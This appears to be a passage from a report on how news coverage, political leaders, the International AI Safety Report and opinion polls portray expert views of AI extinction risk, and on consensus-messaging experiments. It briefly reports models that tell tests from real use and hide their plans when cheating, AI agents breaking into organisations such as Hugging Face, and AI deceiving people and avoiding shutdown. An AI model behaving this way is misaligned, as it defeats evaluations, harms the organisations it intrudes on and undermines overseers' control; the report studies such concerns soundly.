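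Anthis and colleagues add that a simplified warning can have the opposite of its intended effect. Investors who hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict rules" may take in only the first half and see a reason to invest. They cite Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most vocal advocates of slowing AI development, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

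### Two ways to report the same warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led to a week of alarming quotations, which news organisations reported quite differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. It listed risk estimates from Evan Hubinger (over 10%), Hinton (10–20%), Musk (up to 20%) and Dario Amodei (25%), and quoted nobody who doubts the danger. Axios asks why people are racing toward "a technology its own builders believe could destroy us", which implies that the builders all agree.

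The four estimates also concern different events, although listing them together makes them look like estimates of the same thing. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, Hinton's is for extinction with no date given, and Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction.

Axios explained that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", whereas a member of the public hears it as a failure rate. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Most coverage leaves out this explanation, which helps readers interpret the number. It should not reassure them, though, because great uncertainty about a disaster is not evidence that the disaster is unlikely.

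Veiga, writing for the Associated Press five days later, described the same warnings as part of a "long-running debate". Veiga writes that "no one knows" whether the fears are reasonable and that there is no consensus on how likely the various scenarios are, and cites the International AI Safety Report on the limits of current systems. Veiga doesn't quote any named sceptics either. Measuring balance by counting quoted sceptics would therefore give both articles the same score, although only Veiga tells readers directly that experts disagree.

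Small words matter too. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a Scripps News article, attributes the claim to "some researchers" in its headline, but the summary below attributes it to "people in the artificial intelligence industry", without the "some".

### How political leaders describe the risk

Politicians have described the same expert opinion as a grave warning and as a fraud. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in her annual address. In June 2023, an adviser to British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Nerlich describes a cartoon from about that time in which a man in a pub remarks, "They say AI could kill humans within two years." The cartoon turns the adviser's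 warning about what AI might become able to do into a forecast of when it might kill people, and attributes it to an unnamed "they".

By 2026 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, was also warning of the need to stop AI from evading human control. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump played down the need for the government to restrain AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary, as Veiga reports. The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"* (2026).

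A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the word implies that the people who give these warnings don't believe them. The anonymous answers to the Expert Survey contradict that claim about what experts think. Trump may have meant only that the fears are mistaken, which they could be even if they are sincere.

Trump's tone softened during the autumn. In October he announced a government task force on AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The softer tone doesn't show that he has changed his mind about the experts' fears, because these remarks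 are all about policy, and a president can want guardrails against cyberattacks and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the most careful official description of expert opinion. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned it. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, but the independent experts who wrote the text had "full discretion" over it, according to Bengio and colleagues. Governments have more power over the IPCC's climate reports, because they approve the summaries line by line.

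The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts consider it "implausible", others "likely to occur", and others see a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The report also describes a "broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to pose this risk". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose title refers to a consensus on which research to do, quotes this passage to explain that experts have no consensus on the likelihood of losing control.

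This description avoids several mistakes common in the news. It names the event and separates what AI can do now from what it might do later. It also includes the people in the middle, who think a disaster is fairly unlikely but worth preventing. There are probably many of them, judging by the Expert Survey.

The 2026 edition keeps the same judgement with more evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can now tell a test from real use, and that some learn to hide their plans when they cheat on a test. But they write that there is "still insufficient evidence" to determine whether such abilities would lead to a loss of control. They say researchers lack detailed threat models and struggle to judge how dangerous a model would have to be to justify compulsory safeguards.

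The three-way description uses "some" for each group instead of giving shares, so it would fit a field split into equal thirds just as well as one with 98% of experts in a single group. There may have been good reason to distrust the available surveys, but the description could have included their figures with a warning. The claim of a broad consensus about current systems is also hard to check. None of the large surveys of researchers asked about this, so the claim presumably comes from the writers' own knowledge of the field.

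Some readers may distrust the report because its chair, Bengio, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The report is more restrained than *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote. That paper says the harm from losing control could extend to human extinction "according to a large number of AI researchers", and describes some of the scenarios as "difficult-to-dismiss". The difference in tone suggests that the report's many contributors limit the influence of any one person's opinion.

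The report covers only general-purpose AI, though its title suggests a wider scope. It leaves out specialised systems, such as those that score loan applications or match faces for the police, which cause many of the harms that critics of extinction talk want governments to address first. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it describes expert opinion before the event most likely to have changed it.

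## What polls show about the public's view of the risk and of the experts

Pollsters have done little to find out what the public thinks AI experts believe. Measuring perceived agreement would require a question like "What percentage of AI researchers think AI could cause human extinction?" No published poll appears to ask the public such a question about catastrophic risk, or even whether experts agree about it.

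Polls about AI cover many subjects but seldom ask people what they think experts believe. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, with a total of 20 questions about AI. The surveys asked about data centres, household utility costs and the creative arts, but not about what experts believe. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed polling on AI using a database of about 1,800 questions. They note that climate researchers have compared public support for climate action with people's estimates of that support, and they suggest similar work on AI.

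The available evidence is therefore indirect. Polls show how people rate AI scientists and how worried people are themselves, but not what people believe the scientists think. Someone might distrust AI scientists for seeming reckless, or for seeming to exaggerate the danger to get attention.

### The same guess can be too high or too low

Suppose a pollster did ask the public what share of AI experts are concerned about a catastrophe, and the average guess was 50%. Whether that guess was too high or too low, and by how much, would depend on which measured share the pollster compared it with.

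| What the experts said | Measured agreement | Gap for a guess of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is their greatest worry about AI (University College London) | 3% | +47 points |
| Extinction or a similarly bad outcome has at least a 10% chance (2023 Expert Survey) | 38% to 51% | +12 to −1 points |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | about 78% | about −28 points |

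The public's guess about how worried experts are can lead to different conclusions, depending on which expert figure it is compared with. A journalist could use the first figure to write that the public wildly exaggerates experts' worry, or the last to write that the public has no idea how worried they are. The figures from the Expert Survey suggest that the public is roughly right.

None of these measures matches the pollster's question. The 3% figure counts only people's greatest worry, so it is the worst match. The wording behind the 78% is closer, but Field surveyed only 111 people, and saying that researchers *should* be concerned is not quite the same as being concerned.

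It would be better to ask the public to guess how experts answered a question in an existing survey. For example, a pollster could explain that a 2023 survey asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and then ask what percentage of them gave a probability of 10% or more. The survey found 47%, so a guess of 50% would be 3 points above that. This gap is too small to interpret, because nonresponse bias could have moved the survey result by more than 3 points.

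People's guesses can also be far off even when their average is close. If half the public guesses 20% and the other half guesses 80%, the average is 50%, only 3 points from the correct figure, although every individual is wrong by about 30 points. People who have no idea may also say 50%. A pollster would need to publish the spread of the guesses and let people answer "don't know".

### How people rate AI scientists

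The most detailed evidence on how Americans see AI scientists comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They used 13 statements to measure five factors: whether people see scientists as credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether they see the science as self-correcting and beneficial. Members of a national panel rated climate scientists in November 2023, and AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Between 1,538 and 1,716 people took part each time.

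The table gives at least one statement for each factor. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and higher is always more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the scientists' work causes them.

| Factor | Statement about | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Credibility | Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
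| Credibility | Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence | Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiasedness | Overcoming bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Self-correction | Catching mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Benefit | Benefit to me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

A simple average of all 13 ratings is about 3.0 for AI scientists and 3.3 for each of the other groups. The difference is moderate, and AI scientists scored as well as climate scientists on catching mistakes and on personal benefit. Ratings of AI scientists hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even as more Americans used AI.

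AI scientists were rated furthest below scientists in general on trustworthiness, by 0.59 points. Walter and colleagues instead attribute AI scientists' poor overall rating mainly to the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. That statement received the lowest score, but the gap with scientists in general was smaller, at 0.52 points. People seem to see AI scientists as competent, but are unsure whether to trust them and doubt that AI scientists share their values. This could weaken statements about what AI scientists believe, whether they are meant to alarm people or to calm them.

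Political views made little difference to how Americans rated AI scientists. In 2025, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and, in 2023, 1.32 points for climate scientists. Ideology accounted for only 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. Most Americans evidently did not yet see AI scientists as belonging to one political side.

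An "AI scientist" could be a university professor or an employee of OpenAI, and other polls suggest the public trusts some of them much more than others. In September 2026, 24% of American adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults, lists university researchers among the sources people trust most for guidance on AI safety, though one in five trusted nobody. News coverage that mostly quotes people from the industry, as the New York Times articles in Barakat's sample do, may therefore rely on sources that much of the public distrusts.

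The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published the Bryson Gillette poll, and the poll's questions deserve some caution. The pollsters told respondents what experts think rather than asking them. Their description of "superhuman AI" said that many AI researchers believe it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. According to the results, few respondents still expected such a quick transition. The poll can't show whether the sentence influenced anyone, because it had no comparison group that hadn't read the description.

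Bryson Gillette also reports that people who knew more about AI were more worried about it. For example, 79% of those with high knowledge scores considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the score measured whether people knew what AI can already do, including deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. Someone who already feared AI would be more likely to get those answers right, so the test itself accounts for part of the link between knowledge and worry.

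### Whether people who defer to science worry more

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, provides more indirect evidence. About 49% chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale of how risky AI will be for society, and 24% did for how risky it will be for themselves. Only about 26% chose one of the top two answers for how beneficial it will be for society. As in the study by Walter's team, unintended consequences were a common concern. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% expected harmful ones from the use of AI in science and technology, but 51.7% expected valuable ones, so many people must expect both.

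Eom and colleagues divided respondents by how much authority they grant to science, including how far they trust it and how much say they think scientists should have in public decisions. About 48% of those who grant science the most authority chose one of the top two answers for risk to society, compared with 53% of those who grant it the least. If people believed that scientists were alarmed about AI, those who defer most to scientists ought to have been more worried than everyone else.

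People who defer to science may therefore think that scientists are divided, or have no clear impression of what scientists believe. The survey's wording may also explain the result. Its description of AI mentioned self-driving cars, photo apps and music recommendations, which are unlikely to make people think of warnings about extinction. The group that granted science the most authority was twice as likely to expect large benefits from AI as the group that granted it the least, but this is less informative because the researchers defined the groups partly by their confidence in the benefits of science.

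### How worried the public is

In the Quinnipiac University poll of 24–27 September 2026, 38% of 1,202 adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. A week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten consider it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

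The 73% who are concerned about human survival can't be compared with the 47% of researchers who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly say they are somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Many researchers who gave a figure below 10% would probably say the same.

Like researchers in the University College London survey, the public names misuse of AI as a concern more often than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked adults which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

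Many people who worry about AI also distrust the company leaders who warn about it. Quinnipiac found that 73% are concerned about human survival and 74% have little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47% must be in both groups. These people may be frightened partly because they distrust the people in charge. By contrast, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presents a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans are "buying" what AI leaders say about their technology being able to destroy humanity.

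People express less alarm when a poll question makes them choose between two views. *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (BetaNews, 2025) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 49% of adults thought AI was just the latest in a long line of useful technologies, and 49% thought it was very different from earlier ones and threatened to harm people and society. Someone who expects AI to be both useful and dangerous could have chosen either answer.

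It is hard to tell whether the break-ins and warnings of 2026 made the public more worried. YouGov once asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's 38% and 35% are much higher, but Quinnipiac asked about a weaker claim, that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which more people can be expected to worry about.

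Repeated questions are a better guide, and the answers to them have changed little. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. The June poll was taken before the break-ins became public. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. Neither question is about catastrophe, so fear of extinction could have grown without affecting the answers. People's feelings may also have changed more than these totals have. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

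### How wording changes support for a slower pace

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026. In every poll, a majority (55% to 77%) thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | What respondents judged | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
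|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% | 76% | 54% |
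| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow down powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster | 77% | Not published | Not published |

The lowest and highest figures come from polls of American adults taken about a week apart. Chance can't explain a 22-point difference between samples of this size, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a week. But the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems, and about stopping or slowing only until someone can evaluate their safety, while CBS gave no reason for a slowdown and no condition for ending it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop and 14% supported the current pace, compared with 12% and 37% in the CBS poll.

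Only part of this is a framing effect, because a pause with a safety condition is a different policy from an open-ended one, and a person could sensibly support the first and oppose the second. The other three polls were about whether AI is moving too fast, which is a judgement about the present and doesn't commit anyone to a remedy. Fox News and the Economist polled registered voters rather than all adults, which may have affected their results slightly.

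Polls support the claim that just over half of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, and also the claim that more than three-quarters do, so anyone citing either figure should say what the slowdown would involve. Comparisons with the 2023 Expert Survey, in which only 35% of researchers preferred slower progress, also require caution because the researchers answered a different question three years earlier.

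### A party gap that has changed direction

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want a slower pace in all four polls with results by party. The gap was 10 points in the Fox News poll in January and between 22 and 27 points in the three autumn polls. The wording differed, so the wider gap doesn't prove that the parties have moved apart, but they may have. President Trump publicly rejected a slowdown in September, and Democrats made his opposition to regulation an issue in the midterm elections, so some respondents may have been answering partly as his supporters or opponents. Even so, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast in every poll except CBS's.

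Democrats and Republicans disagree more about regulation than about how harmful AI will be. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two answers for risk to society. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from summer 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. But 80% of Democrats in that survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans.

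A few years ago, Republicans were the more worried party on some measures. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 70% of Donald Trump's voters and 60% of Joe Biden's thought AI posed risks to civilization. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University. Liberals also rated AI scientists slightly more favourably than conservatives did in the ratings Walter's team collected, which fits this older pattern.

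Those ratings date from February 2025 or earlier, well before the break-ins and the election campaign. Views of AI scientists may have become more partisan since then. If so, people might start to judge claims about what AI experts believe by which party they seem to help, as many Americans do with claims about climate scientists.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 extinction statement

Polls about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement come closest to testing how the public responds to a view that many experts have endorsed. A few days after the statement appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2023) estimates that 59% of the public agreed with the statement, which ranks extinction from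 AI with nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority, and that 26% disagreed.

Despite this agreement, an estimated 68% of people worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

Rethink Priorities also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of the public would say exactly zero. Researchers in the Expert Survey later that year gave a median of 5%, even though their question also covered severe disempowerment. Taken literally, these answers mean the public was three times as pessimistic as the experts.

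Readers have good reason not to take the public's percentages literally. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, which offered verbal answers instead of percentages, an estimated 66% of the public considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". The two questions may have differed in other ways, but few people would describe a 15% chance of extinction that way. Elsey and Moss themselves warn that people may not fully grasp what the percentages they give imply. Researchers seem to have some of the same trouble with small probabilities, so errors in both medians could distort a comparison between them.

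In a follow-up survey, the same team asked a new sample to explain their answers and categorized the explanations of the 31% who disagreed with the statement. Some explanations fit more than one category.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
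| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was that other dangers were more urgent than AI. Many people named nuclear war and pandemics, or brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger respondents raised this objection more often than older ones (43% compared with 28%). Concern about these other dangers was still common two years later. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change.

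The people who said that AI is not a threat *yet* might also agree with many worried researchers about the facts, since those researchers mostly fear future systems. The two groups differ on whether a future danger calls for action now. Some of the people who said "not yet" may have changed their minds since AI agents began breaking into real organisations.

The list of reasons doesn't include expert opinion, although the researchers recorded themes that only a handful of people raised. Hardly anyone seems to have rejected the statement because experts are divided or because most of them aren't worried. This could mean that expert opinion matters little to people's views of AI, or it could reflect the question, which was about the statement itself. Respondents who didn't know that prominent AI researchers had signed the statement would have had little reason to mention them.

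## Experiments on telling people what experts think

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show whether people would think differently about AI if they knew what AI researchers believe. It does this by telling some people, chosen at random, and comparing them with people who weren't told. The information is usually a consensus message, which states what share of experts hold a view. Nearly all the experiments so far concern climate change, and their standard message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.

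### The gateway belief model

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and three colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, the best-known theory of how consensus messages work. According to the model, a message first raises people's estimates of how many scientists agree about climate change. People then become surer that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and they worry more about it. These changes make them more willing to support action. The message relies on people's habit of assuming that experts who agree are probably right, rather than on policy arguments or evidence about the climate.

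Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested the model in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* by questioning 1,104 Americans at the beginning and end of a survey. In between, most saw the 97% figure as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group did not see it. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points.

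The effect became much smaller at each later step. On scales from 0 to 100, each extra point of perceived agreement went with a 0.15-point rise in the belief that humans cause climate change, so a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement produces about 1.9 points of belief. Following the published figures through the rest of the model gives a rise of about 1.3 points in worry and about half a point in support for action.

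Participants were randomly assigned to see the message or not, so the experiment can test whether it changed their estimates of scientific agreement. The evidence is weaker for the later steps in the chain, where changed estimates affect people's beliefs. People who revised their estimates a lot may have differed from the others in some way that also affected what they believed.

### What the climate experiments found

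*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test, with 10,527 participants. Before seeing any message, they underestimated the 97% scientific agreement by 12 percentage points on average. The table gives the effect of the standard message as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The last column uses *d* to estimate roughly what percentage of the control group would score lower than the average person who read the message. If the message had no effect, this would be 50%.

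| Outcome | Cohen's *d* | Share of the control group below the average reader of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message clearly corrected people's beliefs about what scientists think, but it hardly changed their beliefs about the climate, and its effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't refute the model, which predicts a very small effect on support. If answers about public action had a standard deviation of 20 points, the half-point rise implied by the 2015 study would be a *d* of about 0.03. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found an increase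 in support for action. The effect probably exists, but a single message seems to increase support very little.

Telling people what experts think may do even less to change their behaviour. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited kinds of climate message on 13,544 Americans. One consensus message raised belief in climate change by about three points, more than any other message, but people who read it gave about four points less to environmental causes when they had real money to donate. None of the ten messages increased donations.

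Some psychologists feared that consensus messages would backfire among conservatives, who might feel that scientists were telling them what to think. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence of a general backfire. In the 27-country test, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, probably because their estimates had been further off.

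Results also differ between countries. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that a consensus message raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But chance alone will produce some rises and falls when researchers compare many countries, and Većkalov and colleagues found no sign that the effect on support varied between the 27 countries they studied. In Germany, where most people already accept that humans cause climate change, two earlier studies found that consensus messages improved people's estimates of agreement without changing their broader attitudes.

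Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people respond to science, questions whether laboratory results would hold in everyday life, where people hear competing messages and interpret them to suit their side. Van der Linden's team accepts that a controlled experiment may overstate the effect, but argues that a campaign could repeat the message many times, through people the audience trusts. Researchers can't tell from a survey that shows the message once whether the competing messages or the repetition would matter more.

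The model has had less success with vaccines. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who perceived more scientific agreement were more supportive of vaccination, but telling people about the agreement had no significant effect on ten of twelve measures of belief, worry and policy support. One analysis included only about 600 people, so the study could easily have missed effects as small as those in the climate research. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that changing one belief will change another just because the two are linked.

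### What people infer about the scientists

People who hear that 97% of scientists agree may conclude that the scientists are skilled and have all found the truth, or that they share a bias and would agree whatever the evidence said. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) studied these judgements among 2,545 Americans in *Learning from and about scientists*. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed about human-caused climate change. At each level, they rated their own belief and how skilled and biased they thought the scientists on each side were.

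Among the 847 participants who received no other information, belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement. The perceived skill of the scientists who agreed rose by 0.15 points, and their perceived bias rose by 0.11. Judgements about the scientists accounted for about 45% of the total effect on belief, with perceived skill contributing the most. In two further experiments the shares were 40% and 9%, so the size of this contribution is quite uncertain.

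About a quarter of participants tended to become less convinced as agreement rose. Belief fell for 54% of them when agreement went from 97% to 99%, but many of these declines could be noise. Two extra points of agreement should raise belief by only about half a point, and people who answer a question twice on a 100-point scale often give slightly different answers.

Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science. This raised belief by a further 2.4 points, apparently by making the scientists who agree seem more skilled. AI safety is a young field, so it could hardly use the same approach.

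These findings matter for AI because Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust climate scientists. If a message about researchers' fears made the researchers seem reckless for continuing to build AI, it could leave people more worried about AI and less willing to listen to AI experts.

### The closest test on AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) applies the gateway belief model to AI. It reports two preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Messages about scientific consensus led people to perceive more agreement among scientists, which gave them more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These in turn increased their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness.

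Favourable beliefs played a larger part in the process when people doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and hope played a larger part when people were confident that scientists can.

The messages concerned "socially good" AI, not catastrophic risk. The study is evidence that people's views of AI can respond to what they think scientists believe, but a warning could work quite differently. These messages increased support partly by giving people hope, whereas a message about extinction would presumably produce fear. Supporting research into useful AI also requires very little of people. After a warning, they might have to accept slower progress or stricter rules, and someone who believed the warning could still reject the rules because they thought stricter rules would help China.

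The reported increases are also indirect. The message raised perceived agreement, and people who perceived more agreement were more supportive. But people who read the message may not have been more supportive on average than those who didn't, because it might also have lowered some people's support for other reasons.

Messages about the expert consensus on climate change work by correcting an underestimate, but nobody has established that the public underestimates how many AI researchers are worried. Someone who assumes that 80% of these researchers expect a real chance of extinction would lower that estimate after reading an accurate survey result. If the gateway belief model holds for AI, that person should then become less worried.

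Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The positive version reduced support for regulating AI. Neither version was about what experts think, but the result suggests that information can change people's opinions on AI policy.

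### Telling people that experts disagree

An honest message about the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to mention that experts disagree, and climate research has found that news of disagreement weakens support for action. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which Americans saw a misleading petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists denied that humans were changing the climate. In the larger experiment, with 755 participants, people who saw the petition estimated scientific agreement at 63%, compared with 72% in the control group. Their support for action was also slightly lower, at 5.24 compared with 5.44 on a seven-point scale.

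Even a fairly small amount of dissent among scientists can reduce support for policies. Logemann and colleagues describe an earlier study by Aklin and Urpelainen, in which people supported environmental policies less when they read that 80% of scientists agreed than when they read that 98% did.

The petition misled people about a subject on which experts largely agree, so the fall in perceived agreement made their estimates less accurate. If people heard that AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, a similar fall might bring their estimates closer to the truth. The effect on policy could also differ, because although some people treat disagreement as a reason to wait, others might think a technology calls for more caution if its own experts can't agree on whether it is safe.

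Hearing that scientists disagree doesn't necessarily destroy trust in them. Judging by figures from Orchinik and colleagues, when agreement falls from 99% to 50%, people rate scientists in the majority view about 7 points lower on skill, but also about 5 points lower on bias. People seem to see scientists who disagree as somewhat less able but somewhat more independent. *Preregistration*, the published plan for a large trial of messages about climate scientists, cites a study in which scientists seemed more expert when they presented arguments for both sides. There appears to be no published experiment in which people were told that AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk and their trust in those researchers was then measured.

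### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into two steps. Talk of extinction must have some effect, such as increasing hype and investment in AI, and that effect must then draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt, because the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and a company that attracts more investment may also attract more scrutiny.

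Hoes and Gilardi tested whether individual members of the public are distracted in this way. Between February and June 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

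The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall, and in February people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. In June, every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about extinction.

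The best evidence for distraction comes from the May experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. The larger June experiment found a slight difference in the opposite direction. A large and reliable distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but the results can't rule out a small one.

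Rating scales may also be a lenient test of whether one concern displaces another, because people can rate every danger highly, while in politics and journalism one subject often has to displace another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

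### Extinction as the weakest reason to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict these results. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a politician. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst.

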